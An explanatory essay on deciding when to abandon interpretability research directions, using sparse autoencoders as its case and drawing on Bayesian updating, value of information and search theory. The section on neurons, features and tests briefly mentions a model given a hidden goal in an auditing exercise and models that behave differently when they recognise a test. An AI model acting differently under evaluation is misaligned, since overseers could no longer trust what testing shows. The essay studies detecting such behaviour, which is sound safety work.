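# When to abandon an interpretability research direction after early discouraging results

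## The decision and the ideas needed to follow it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. The developers of a large language model design its training process, but they do not write the internal numbers that training produces, and they usually do not know what those numbers do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its inner mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. They judged the field to be far from most of its goals.

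Interpretability methods often look good on chosen examples and then disappoint. In a typical case, a team has worked for months on a method for reading a model's internal states. The method does poorly in its first serious tests, and an older method that needs fewer resources does as well or better. The team can continue, change the method, pause, or abandon the direction. Pausing differs from abandoning only if the team has some idea of what would make it resume the work.

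The decision is whether to abandon a research direction, meaning a line of work with one central idea or method, broader than a single project. To pivot is to move people and money from one direction to another. A revival is serious new work on a direction that most researchers had dropped. Large laboratories have faced this decision recently. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team moved away from the method it had spent much of 2024 on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from a long-term programme of full understanding towards work that should help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include new needs, such as investigating misbehaviour by deployed models, so a team can pivot because other work has become more urgent, even if the old direction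 has not failed.

### What may have failed

A poor result may come from a faulty implementation, a faulty direction, or a goal that nobody can reach. Sparse autoencoders, the method Google DeepMind moved away from, can illustrate all three. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active features, which researchers try to interpret.

The implementation is the particular version a team built and tested. In a Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) suspected that their training data had caused their disappointing results, because their autoencoders had not been trained on a chat model's own replies. Further training on such replies raised the scores, but not enough to match the simpler method.

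The direction is at fault when every reasonable version of it has the same flaw. For example, sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that each concept adds its own fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers, and that the pattern is stronger when the concept is more present. If a model stores a concept in some other way, better training data will not help. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that the assumption fails for some concepts in some models.

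Many who worked on sparse autoencoders wanted a complete inventory of the concepts a model really uses. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether such "true concepts" exist. A team that gives up this goal can still use the method for a less ambitious purpose. Smith and colleagues, for example, found their autoencoders useful for spotting errors in a dataset.

Sam Marks, a researcher who debated these results with the DeepMind team, argued that if sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations badly, that counts against sparse autoencoders. If a method that doesn't use the model's internals does the task better, he argued, that counts against interpretability as a whole, because the task didn't need it. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a fault in the method is worth repairing, and Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental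 ones. A team that misjudges this can abandon a good direction too early or spend years trying to repair a bad one.

### Who decides

A researcher, a team and a field can have good reason to act differently on the same evidence. A researcher has particular skills and is choosing how to spend a few working years. Researchers may also disagree with their own team. When Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the pursuit of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao added that the essay did not necessarily represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team.

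A team has a shared budget and purpose, and often a time limit. Google DeepMind wanted work that would be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the next two to five years in case very capable AI arrives by then. A team that expects to have thirty years could see the same test results and continue with the research direction.

A field's division of effort depends on the choices of many teams, funders and individuals. Whether one team should leave a direction is therefore a separate question from how many people should work on it, and that number may be small but not zero. Smith and colleagues moved their own effort elsewhere and speculated that the community had somewhat over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but they also wrote that they were not saying no one should work on them. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes a wider debate between "pragmatic" interpretability,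 which ties research to measurable safety tasks, and "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a full understanding from the bottom up. Google DeepMind takes the pragmatic side but still called the ambitious programme one bet among several.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A mistaken stop is abandoning a direction when further work on it would have been worthwhile, and a mistaken continuation is carrying on when further work will not be. Both are wasteful, but they leave different evidence.

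Suppose two teams work on equally good methods and early tests are noisy. One team gets lucky results, overrates its method and continues, and its later tests correct the estimate. The other underrates its method after unlucky results and stops, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Anyone who learns by repeating what worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially novel or risky ones. Cutting a direction back instead of closing it does not remove the bias, because Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that it remains even when the learner only samples the worse-looking option less often. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability also end up underestimating an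 option's expected value.

A team that guards against abandoning good directions is more likely to persist with bad ones. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with options that are poor in both the short and the long run. A team can trade one error for the other by being more or less patient, but it needs better information to reduce both.

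The asymmetry also distorts the historical record. Researchers who wrongly continue a direction leave evidence in budgets and a growing list of failed tests, but a mistaken stop becomes apparent only if someone else revives the direction and succeeds. Successful revivals therefore show that mistaken stops happen, but not how often. A direction that nobody revived may have been worthless, or it may have been promising but had unlucky early results.

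Unpublished failures, by contrast, encourage researchers to continue. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes a hypothetical case in which ten teams try the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. Two report that the idea beats existing methods. An eleventh team that reads the literature will find two successes and no failures, and may well try the idea too.

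### Neurons, features and tests

A neuron is a unit in a neural network that outputs a single number, called its activation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages or steam engines.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what counts as one concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two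 settings: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if classified by its inputs but only one if classified by its output.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons could store three concepts as the activation pairs (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which form arrows 120 degrees apart. The test for a concept multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that concept's pair and adds the results. When only the first concept is present, the tests give 1, −½ and −½, so the first concept scores highest. When all three are present at full strength, the activations cancel to 0 and every test gives 0. The scheme therefore works only while few concepts are active at once, a condition that Sharkey and colleagues include in their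 statement of the hypothesis. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, since the first neuron in the example changes its activation for all three. Researchers dispute whether real models work this way. Cammarata, who helped to find the early evidence, now argues that researchers misread it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlap in the channel that carries information between a model's layers but not in the neurons.

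A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes in a model's activations, rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the original activations from those features. Training pushes it to rebuild them accurately while keeping most features switched off. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might find concepts no one had thought of, because researchers don't specify which ones to look for.

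A linear probe starts from a concept that a person has already chosen. To detect harmful requests, a researcher records a model's activations on requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless", then fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. Probes are simple to build, but they need carefully chosen examples, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and may miss what causes the model's behaviour.

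A baseline is a simpler existing method that a new one has to beat. Linear probes are often the baseline for SAEs. A baseline doesn't have to use the inside of a model. Marks reports that searching by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it.

A downstream task is a practical task that you can describe without mentioning interpretability. Flagging harmful requests, even disguised ones, is a downstream task, but finding features that people can read is not. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, Google DeepMind wants future models to behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. Its proposed proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test and suppress that difference.

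### Why interpretability makes the choice hard

Someone who builds a chess program can count its wins, but there is no comparable count for an SAE because nobody has a list of the language model's true concepts to compare the SAE's features with. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the field has no accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful.

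Researchers have had to use other measures, usually how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind admits improving such scores without knowing what they meant. Zero error would be excellent but seems unrealistic, and no one could say what an SAE could do once its error was smaller but still well above zero.

Tests on artificial data show that the score can be badly misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on data whose true features the experimenters had chosen. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, yet three of the four designs recovered only the most frequent features, 7–9% of the total. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) extended the approach to more than 16,000 features, some of them correlated or in hierarchies, and found that one family of SAEs rebuilt the data better by exploiting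 the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial model to check whether several popular scores track quality, a check that is not possible with real language models.

The designers of the artificial model gave every feature its own fixed pattern, which is what SAEs assume about real models. These experiments can therefore expose a poor implementation, but they cannot show whether the assumption is true of a real language model. This limit matters when choosing between repairing the method and abandoning the direction, because the direction rests on that assumption.

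Researchers don't need a list of true concepts to use a downstream task, since they can check directly whether a detector catches harmful requests. But failure on such a task has several possible causes. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had failed to capture the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept, in which case the SAEs were working as intended. The task may also be a bad test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe on new kinds of harmful request, and Smith and colleagues conceded that in hindsight they were much less sure it should have.

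Other tests are too hard to help a team choose between two methods. According to Gao, the strongest measures of full understanding that researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of zero. Gao sees this as good news, because weaker measures still leave much room to record progress.

### Evidence that bears on the choice

A team can use probability and decision theory to work out how far a poor result should lower its confidence and when one more test is worth running, if it can estimate how often good directions produce poor early results. Mathematical models of research communities show how choices that are sensible for each team can lead to a bad division of effort, though the scientists in those models are much simpler than real ones. Medical researchers have experience with stopping rules that they set before seeing the data, but a trial usually tests one fixed treatment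 against an agreed outcome, while an interpretability method changes as the team works on it.

Case histories from interpretability are the closest match, but they are few and recent, and some are still unfolding. Neuroscience has older cases, in which an abandoned direction has had decades to come back. In both fields, people mostly write about directions that became famous, so the cases are not a fair sample. Large datasets on persistence in other kinds of work avoid that problem, but people who persist differ in many ways from people who quit, and only an experiment that assigns the choice at random can separate the effect of persisting from the effect of those differences. The stopping rules that interpretability researchers propose fit the daily work best, but they mainly record what experienced people believe and don't establish whether teams that follow them choose better.

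## What probability and decision theory say about stopping

Probability theory gives a rule for revising confidence after a failed test, and decision theory gives a rule for acting on the revised confidence. In an invented example, a team gives its research direction a 30% chance of being good, meaning that it would succeed if the team finished the work. A good direction passes an early test 60% of the time, and a bad one passes 15% of the time through luck or a flaw in the test. The team's direction fails its first test.

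### How far a failure should lower confidence

The calculation is simplest with odds, the chance that the direction is good divided by the chance that it is bad. The team starts with odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the direction is good, divided by its probability if the direction is bad. Good directions fail the test 40% of the time and bad ones 85% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.85, or 0.47. Bayes' rule says to multiply the two numbers:

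new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 0.43 × 0.47 = 0.20

Odds of 0.20 correspond to a probability of 0.20/1.20, or about 17%. Of 1,000 such directions, 120 of the 300 good ones and 595 of the 700 bad ones fail, so good directions account for 120 of the 715 failures, which is also about 17%.

A second, independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.47 again. They fall to 0.095, which is a probability of about 9%.

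A pass moves the odds further than a failure does, because bad directions rarely pass this test but good ones often fail it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.60/0.15, or 4, so a team that fails once and then passes ends up with about a 45% probability that the direction is good, well above where it started. If the test were so hard that good directions failed it 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a failure would be 0.94, and the team would have almost no reason to change its mind after failing.

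### Failures with a common cause

The 9% figure assumes that the second failure is independent of the first. Two tests that use the same badly labelled dataset will tend to fail together whether or not the direction is good. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared flaw like this makes the second test repeat the first result, and a 50% chance that the second test is independent. A good direction that has failed once then fails again 70% of the time, and a bad one 92.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the second failure rises to 0.76, and the probability that the direction is good is about 13% after both failures. If the second test were certain to repeat the first result, that probability would stay at 17%.

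Smith and colleagues suspected that unsuitable training data held back their sparse autoencoders. If so, every test of those autoencoders shared the fault, and five failures would be much weaker evidence against the method than five failures by separately built versions. A team will learn more from its next test if it changes whatever could have caused the last failure.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument beyond physics. To predict a result, scientists also need auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, they cannot decide by logic alone whether to give up the hypothesis or one of these assumptions. In interpretability, the auxiliary assumptions include correct code, suitable training data and a test that depends on what the method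 is supposed to find.

Suppose, in the same example, that a quarter of first implementations have a serious bug. A good direction passes 75% of the time without the bug but only 15% of the time with it, the same as a bad direction. The average for good directions is still 60%, so after one failure the chance that the direction is good is again 17%. But now the team can look for the bug. If it finds one, the failure was uninformative, and that chance goes back to 30%. If it rules the bug out, the chance falls to 11%.

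Checking for a bug can therefore matter as much as running another test. But a determined team can always find some auxiliary assumption to blame for a failure, and Bayes' rule guards against this only if the team estimates honestly how common such faults are. In the example, the failure raises the chance of a bug from 25% to only about 30%, so it would be wrong to conclude without further evidence that there was probably a bug. A team that looks for bugs only after failures will also fail to check results that passed by luck.

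### What one more test is worth

The team also needs payoffs to decide what to do. Suppose success is worth 100 and finishing the work takes effort worth 10, in whatever unit the team uses. If the direction is bad, the team loses the 10 and gets nothing. Abandoning the direction is worth 0.

Before any test, finishing has an expected value of 0.30 × 100 − 10, or 20. After one failure, the expected value is 0.168 × 100 − 10, or about 6.8, so the team should still finish. After two failures, it is 0.087 × 100 − 10, or about −1.3. The break-even probability is 10%, the cost divided by the payoff. Clinical researchers deciding whether to end a trial early often look at conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed given its results so far. Here the payoff matters as much as the chance, so a direction with an 11% chance of success is worth finishing.

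After its first failure, the team could run one more test before choosing whether to continue. The direction would have a 22.6% chance of passing. A pass would raise the chance that the direction is good to 45%, and finishing would then be worth 34.7. After a second failure, that chance would fall to 9%, and the team would stop and get 0. Running the test first is therefore worth 0.226 × 34.7, or about 7.81. Finishing without the test is worth 6.78, so the test adds about 1.03. If the test costs more than that and the team has to decide straight afterwards, it should skip the test and finish the work.

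The general formula for the value of sample information is

value = E[ max E(payoff | action, result) ] − max E(payoff | action)

Here E means the expected value, and each "max" picks the best action. The first term is the value of the best action after the team sees the test result, averaged over the possible results. The second term is the value of the best action given what the team knows now. The difference is never negative, because the team can always ignore a result, and it is zero when no possible result would change the team's choice. The team then has to subtract the cost of the test from this difference.

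A perfect test, which would always show whether the direction is good, would be worth about 8.3 after the first failure, because it would save the team the finishing cost of 10 in the 83% of cases where the direction is bad. No test can be worth more, so 8.3 is an upper limit on the testing budget.

With a 30% initial chance of success, a single test is worth nothing, because even a failure would leave the chance at 17%, above the break-even point, and the team would finish the work either way. But a plan to run a second test if the first one fails is worth about 0.74 before costs, because two failures would lead the team to stop. A team that values each test separately could wrongly conclude that testing is pointless.

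After the second failure, finishing now loses money on average, but the team should not necessarily abandon the direction yet. A third test has a 19% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the chance of success to 28%, which would make finishing worthwhile again. That test is worth about 3.3, three times as much as the second, because the team is now close to the break-even point and a result can easily change the decision. If the team knows that it could run a third test at the same price, it should be willing to pay up to about 2.0 for the second one, not 1.03. All these figures assume that the failures are independent.

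### Why money already spent does not count

Suppose the team has already spent 15 on the direction. After one failure, its expected total is 6.8 − 15 = −8.2 if it finishes and −15 if it stops, so finishing is still better by 6.8. Past spending lowers both totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Likewise, after two failures, finishing is worse by 1.3 however much the team has spent. People often let past spending influence the decision anyway.

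Past work can still affect the decision by lowering future costs. A team that has already built its software has less left to spend, and the decision should use that remaining cost. Past costs can also be evidence about future ones. A team that has taken twice as long as planned over the first half should probably raise its estimate for the second half, although Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, assume that what a team learns along the way does not help it predict its remaining costs. They also note an exception to the rule about sunk costs, since past spending can affect the best choice if people become more or less willing to take risks as their money runs down.

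### Staged funding as an option to stop

So far the team has had to commit the full 10 needed to finish up front. Most research can be stopped partway, and that option is valuable. Suppose that after two failures the team can split the work into a first stage that takes 2 and shows for certain whether the direction is good, and a second stage that takes 8. The team spends 2, and with a probability of 8.7% it goes on to spend 8 more and earn 100. The expected value is −2 + 0.087 × (100 − 8), or about 6.0, compared with −1.3 when the team had to commit to all of the work. The work is worth starting as long as the team finds out whether the direction is good before it has spent about 8.5 of the 10.

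Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, derive the condition for a project with two stages. The stages cost K₁ and K₂, and the project has an expected reward of R, which the developer collects only after completing both. The first stage shifts the estimate of the reward up or down by σ₁ with equal probability, and the second shifts it by a smaller amount. Someone who has to decide once and for all should reject the project if R is less than K₁ + K₂. Someone who can stop after a bad first stage should start even such a project if

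R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂

The first-stage cost counts twice because the developer always pays it but goes on to the second stage only half the time. A large σ₁ favours going ahead because it measures how much the developer learns from the first stage. Half of these projects end after the first stage and produce no return. Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling the money spent on them wasted, since being able to stop early made the projects worth starting.

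They applied the idea to a real policy question from 1980, whether the US government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. In their base case, a $10 billion programme would reduce the uncertainty about the eventual cost by $10 a barrel. They calculated that the programme was worth starting even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. Nobody would build an industry at that expected cost, but the government would be paying to find out whether the true cost was much lower, and it could stop if it was not.

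Roberts and Weitzman extend this to a project that the funder can review at any moment. Let C be the expected cost of completing it, μ the expected benefit once it is complete, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, a measure of how uncertain it is. They assume that the uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The best rule is then to continue as long as

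C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases where Y is at least μ. If there is no uncertainty, the rule reduces to the ordinary one, which is to continue if the benefit covers the cost. With C = 10 and σ = 10, an expected benefit of about 3 is enough. Once σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the funder should sometimes continue even when the expected benefit is negative. With σ = 20, for example, the cutoff is about −10. The funder would never accept such a loss, because it would stop before completion.

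The argument favours giving uncertain directions a little money more often than intuition might suggest, but it works only if the funder actually stops when the results are bad. A team that always finds a reason to fund the next stage has no option to stop, and it should use the stricter all-or-nothing rule from the start. Roberts and Weitzman also assume that beliefs change gradually as small amounts of information arrive, so their formula does not cover research that seems to make no progress for years before a sudden breakthrough.

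### Doing the most informative steps first

A team that can choose the order of its steps can make the option to stop more valuable. Roberts and Weitzman point out that the best order starts with the stages that reduce uncertainty most per unit of cost, because the funder then spends the least before learning whether to continue. In aircraft development, wind-tunnel tests on small models are one such stage.

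The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives similar advice for research projects in which several steps must all succeed. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* summarises his rule as starting with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time. Many people start with the easy parts, which feel productive, but they lose that time if the hard part turns out to be impossible. A quicker check should sometimes come before the hardest part, though, if the hardest part would take a long time.

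One of Steinhardt's two ways to compare tasks is by the expected time saved. Suppose that the team in the example has to train a larger version of its method, which takes 15 working days and has a 50% chance of success. It also has to beat a linear probe on a small sample, which takes 2 days and has a 60% chance of success. If the team starts with the probe comparison, there is a 40% chance that it fails and the team avoids 15 days of training, which saves 6 days on average. If the team starts with the training, there is a 50% chance that it fails and the team avoids the 2-day comparison, which saves 1 day on average. The comparison should therefore come first, even though it is more likely to succeed.

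The other measure is the failure rate. If a task has a probability p of success and takes time T, and failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while the task is going on, then failures arrive at a rate of

λ = −ln(p) / T

The comparison has a failure rate of 0.26 per day and the training 0.05, so the order is the same. The failure rate is easier to use with many tasks, because the team only has to sort them from highest to lowest. The two measures can disagree when the numbers are close, because expected time saved assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a task.

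A team can often improve on the best order of checks by inventing a check that takes less work, such as inspecting a few examples by hand before building a large dataset. Such a check has value only if a bad result would make the team change its plans. It can also mislead if the method works only at a large scale, because a small test would then fail for good and bad directions alike, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

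### Choosing between several directions

A team that abandons a direction usually has something else to work on. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward x. Opening a box costs money, and in the end the searcher can keep only the best reward found. Each box has a reservation value z, which satisfies

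cost = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting any shortfall as zero. A searcher who already held a reward of exactly z would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of z, and to stop when the best reward found so far is higher than the z of every unopened box.

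When a direction is worth R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, z is R minus the ratio of the cost to the probability of success. In the example, z is about 67 before the test and 100 − 10/0.168, or about 40, after one failure. After a second failure it is −15, so the team should not finish the work even if it has no alternative.

Suppose the team also has a safer direction, which has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 40 and takes resources worth 5 to try. Its expected net value is 0.5 × 40 − 5, or 15, compared with 6.8 for the long shot. But its z is only 40 − 5/0.5, or 30, so by Weitzman's rule the team should try the long shot first.

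| | Chance of success | Payoff | Cost | Expected net value | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot, after one failure | 17% | 100 | 10 | 6.8 | 40 |
| Safer direction | 50% | 40 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Starting with the long shot is better because a team that starts with the safer direction will always end up trying both. If the safer direction fails, the team will try the long shot. If it succeeds, the team holds 40, and the long shot is still just worth trying because its z is slightly above 40. A team that starts with the long shot has a 17% chance of winning 100 and not needing to spend 5 on the safer direction, which saves 0.17 × 5, or about 0.8, on average. The full plan is worth 19.3 with the long shot first and 18.4 with the safer direction first.

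Weitzman's example has the same pattern. An organisation is choosing which of two technologies to develop first. One will save it either 100 or 55, while the other has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safer technology is cheaper and quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for the risky one. Yet the organisation should start with the risky one, though this raises the value of the full plan only from 55.9 to 56.3.

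The result also depends on strong assumptions, many of which Weitzman calls unrealistic. The most important here is that the searcher can open as many boxes as it likes. If the team in the example has time for only one direction, it should choose the safer one, which is worth 15, compared with 6.8 for the riskier one. A researcher with a two-year contract may be in that position, while a large laboratory may not be. A team that expects very capable AI within a few years also has less time to try something else if a risky direction fails.

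Weitzman also assumes that only the best reward counts. That is reasonable for two methods of detecting the same harmful requests, because a developer may need only the better one, but less so when one method finds errors in datasets and another detects harmful requests, since both would be useful. The searcher must also open boxes one at a time and learns a box's contents only after paying its full cost. The rule doesn't account for risk aversion either.

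Finally, Weitzman's rule requires the rewards to be independent. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both work best if a model stores each concept as a fixed pattern in its activations, so a failure that counts against this assumption should lower a team's confidence in both methods. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a search model in which failures in one set of research projects change the chance of finding a success among the rest. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a box whose reward is closely related to the others, because opening it reveals something about them. He saw no simple rule for such cases, but he still expected any good search strategy to include something like his own rule, while admitting that this might be wishful thinking.

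### The Gittins index

In Weitzman's model, the searcher learns everything about a box by opening it once, but researchers usually learn how good a direction is gradually. The standard model for gradual learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each time the player pulls an arm, they get a reward and learn something about that arm. Researchers also use bandits to model whole scientific communities.

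The Gittins index gives each option a number, and the player always chooses the option with the highest number. To define an option's index, suppose the player also has a guaranteed reward available, and can work on the option for as long as it seems promising before switching to the reward. The index is the largest guaranteed reward at which the player would still be willing to start on the option. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) lists bandits and Weitzman's boxes among the problems that this method solves optimally. For a box that takes one step to open, the index equals z.

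In the example, the long shot has a z of 40 after one failure if the team has to spend the whole 10 at once. Suppose the team can first spend 1 on another test, then spend the 10 to finish the work only if the test succeeds. The test has a 22.6% chance of success, so the team expects to spend 1 + 0.226 × 10 = 3.26. The direction's chance of success falls from 17% to 10%, because a good direction can fail the test and be abandoned. Even so, z rises to 100 − 3.26/0.101, or about 68, which puts the long shot much further ahead of the safer direction.

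The index also depends on how much future rewards are discounted. *Lecture 16* (Singla, 2022) opens a proof of the Gittins result with a company that earns 10 a year. It can give up its profits for five years for a 50% chance of earning 11 a year afterwards instead of 10. Without discounting, the company gives up 50 for an expected gain of 0.5 a year, so it needs 100 years of that gain to break even. With discounting, the investment pays only if the company values a profit next year at more than 99% of the same profit today.

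Scully and Terenin caution that the Gittins index is exactly optimal for only a limited range of problems. In the standard bandit problem, an option doesn't change while the player works on another. This often isn't true in research, because other teams publish results, computers get cheaper and new models become available. A direction can therefore become more promising after a team has left it, so a team that uses the index should recalculate it for its abandoned directions from time to time.

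Some evidence suggests that scientists already reason roughly this way. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific laboratories allocate resources, found that the labs considered the value of gaining information when making decisions. In simulations where the labs did not explore, they produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations. But this evidence concerns exploration in general, and a lab that is good at trying new ideas may still be bad at deciding when to drop an old one.

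### When the alternative is to look for a new idea

All the models so far assume that the alternatives are already known, but a team that abandons its main direction may have to spend months looking for a new one. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) examines how long a firm should work on an uncertain project when its only alternative is to search for another. Continuing the current project delays finding a better one, but stopping too early forfeits a success that may have been close.

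*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, three researchers' summary of their results for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the best time to stop hardly depends on the project's chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. A team mainly needs to know how quickly it can find new projects and how quickly its successful projects usually succeed. The faster it finds new projects, the less time it should spend on one that remains unresolved.

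This seems to contradict the earlier calculations, in which everything turned on whether the chance of success was above 10%. A simplified version of the problem shows why it does not. Suppose that a team wants as many successes per year as possible. Each new project has the same chance p of being good. A good one takes 12 months on average to succeed, with success equally likely in each month of work, and a bad one never succeeds. Let u be the time after which the team gives up, and s the time it takes to find a new project, both measured as multiples of those 12 months. The best u satisfies

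eᵘ − 1 − u = s / (1 − p)

The table gives the number of months the team should work on an unresolved project.

| Time to find a new project | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |

When p, the chance of success, rises from 5% to 30%, the team should wait only about a month or two longer. When the search takes a year instead of three months, it should wait six or seven months longer. The chance of success matters little because it affects both the current project and the next one. If most ideas fail, both are probably bad. In the earlier example, the alternative was worth 0 or had a fixed value, so it looked better when the direction's chance of success fell.

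The right model depends on the team's situation. A team with a promising alternative should compare the two directions, and its estimate of the chance of success will matter a great deal. A team with no other plan, in a field where all ideas are about equally uncertain, can do fairly well with a time limit based on its own speed. But McCardle and colleagues' result does not justify the same patience if early tests show that the project is worse than a typical new one. The two chances then no longer cancel out, and the team should leave sooner.

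### The numbers the theory cannot supply

Every calculation in the main example used an initial probability, a payoff and the test's two error rates. Decision theory shows how to combine these numbers, but the team has to get them from somewhere else. Modest disagreements about them lead to different decisions.

The initial probability, or prior, determines how many failures a team should tolerate. If everything else in the example stays the same and the team must either finish or abandon the work without running extra tests, a team that starts at 15% should stop after one failure, one that starts at 30% after two, and one that starts at 50% after three. All three are reasoning correctly from the same evidence. A team could base its prior on how often similar directions have succeeded, but interpretability is a young field with few finished cases, and people can disagree about which ones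 are similar.

Changing the payoff has a comparable effect. If success is worth 50 instead of 100, the break-even probability is 20% and one failure is enough to stop. If success is worth 200, the break-even probability is 5% and the team should continue until the third failure. In practice, researchers can disagree about the payoff by much more than a factor of two. A researcher who thinks that a full understanding of neural networks could prevent a catastrophe will give success an enormous payoff, and can then justify continuing after almost any number of failures. The calculation then helps little unless the researcher compares the direction with other ways of preventing the same catastrophe, which would also have enormous payoffs.

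The test's error rates are the hardest to estimate. If good directions pass early tests only 30% of the time instead of 60%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.82, and the team should stop after seven independent failures instead of two. To find the true rate, someone would have to count how many of the directions that eventually proved good had failed at first. That count would miss good directions that everyone abandoned after early failures, so early failure looks like a stronger sign of a bad direction than it is.

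Researchers can estimate error rates directly on artificial data with known features, but for a real language model they have to judge how often a working method would have failed the same test.

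## Models of how a research community should divide its effort

A team can do all of these calculations correctly and still contribute to a bad result for its field. Suppose twenty teams have the same evidence about a direction and the same alternatives. If they all apply the same rule, they will abandon the direction at about the same time, and nobody will remain to find out whether the early tests were misleading.

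Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces the problem with an invented episode from eighteenth-century chemistry. The evidence favours the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a special substance, by 0.51 to 0.49. An experiment by Antoine Lavoisier then reverses the figures, and soon every rational chemist has changed sides. Someone in charge of chemistry would want some of them to change more slowly, because the evidence is still so evenly balanced.

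Kitcher gives two real examples of scientists who held out. Joseph Priestley still defended phlogiston in the 1790s, when almost everyone else had dropped it. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Du Toit was right and Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks science was better off for having both. The case for keeping a few people on a direction therefore doesn't depend on their turning out to be right.

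### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have looked for a rule that tells scientists when to abandon a line of research. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of assumptions its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away past failures.

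For sparse autoencoders, the hard core would include the assumption that a model stores each concept as a fixed pattern, and the protective belt would include the choice of training data. A team that blames its training data for a failure can make a progressive adjustment by predicting which tests a retrained version will pass. If the retrained version passes none of them and the team then blames the size of the dictionary, the programme has started to degenerate.

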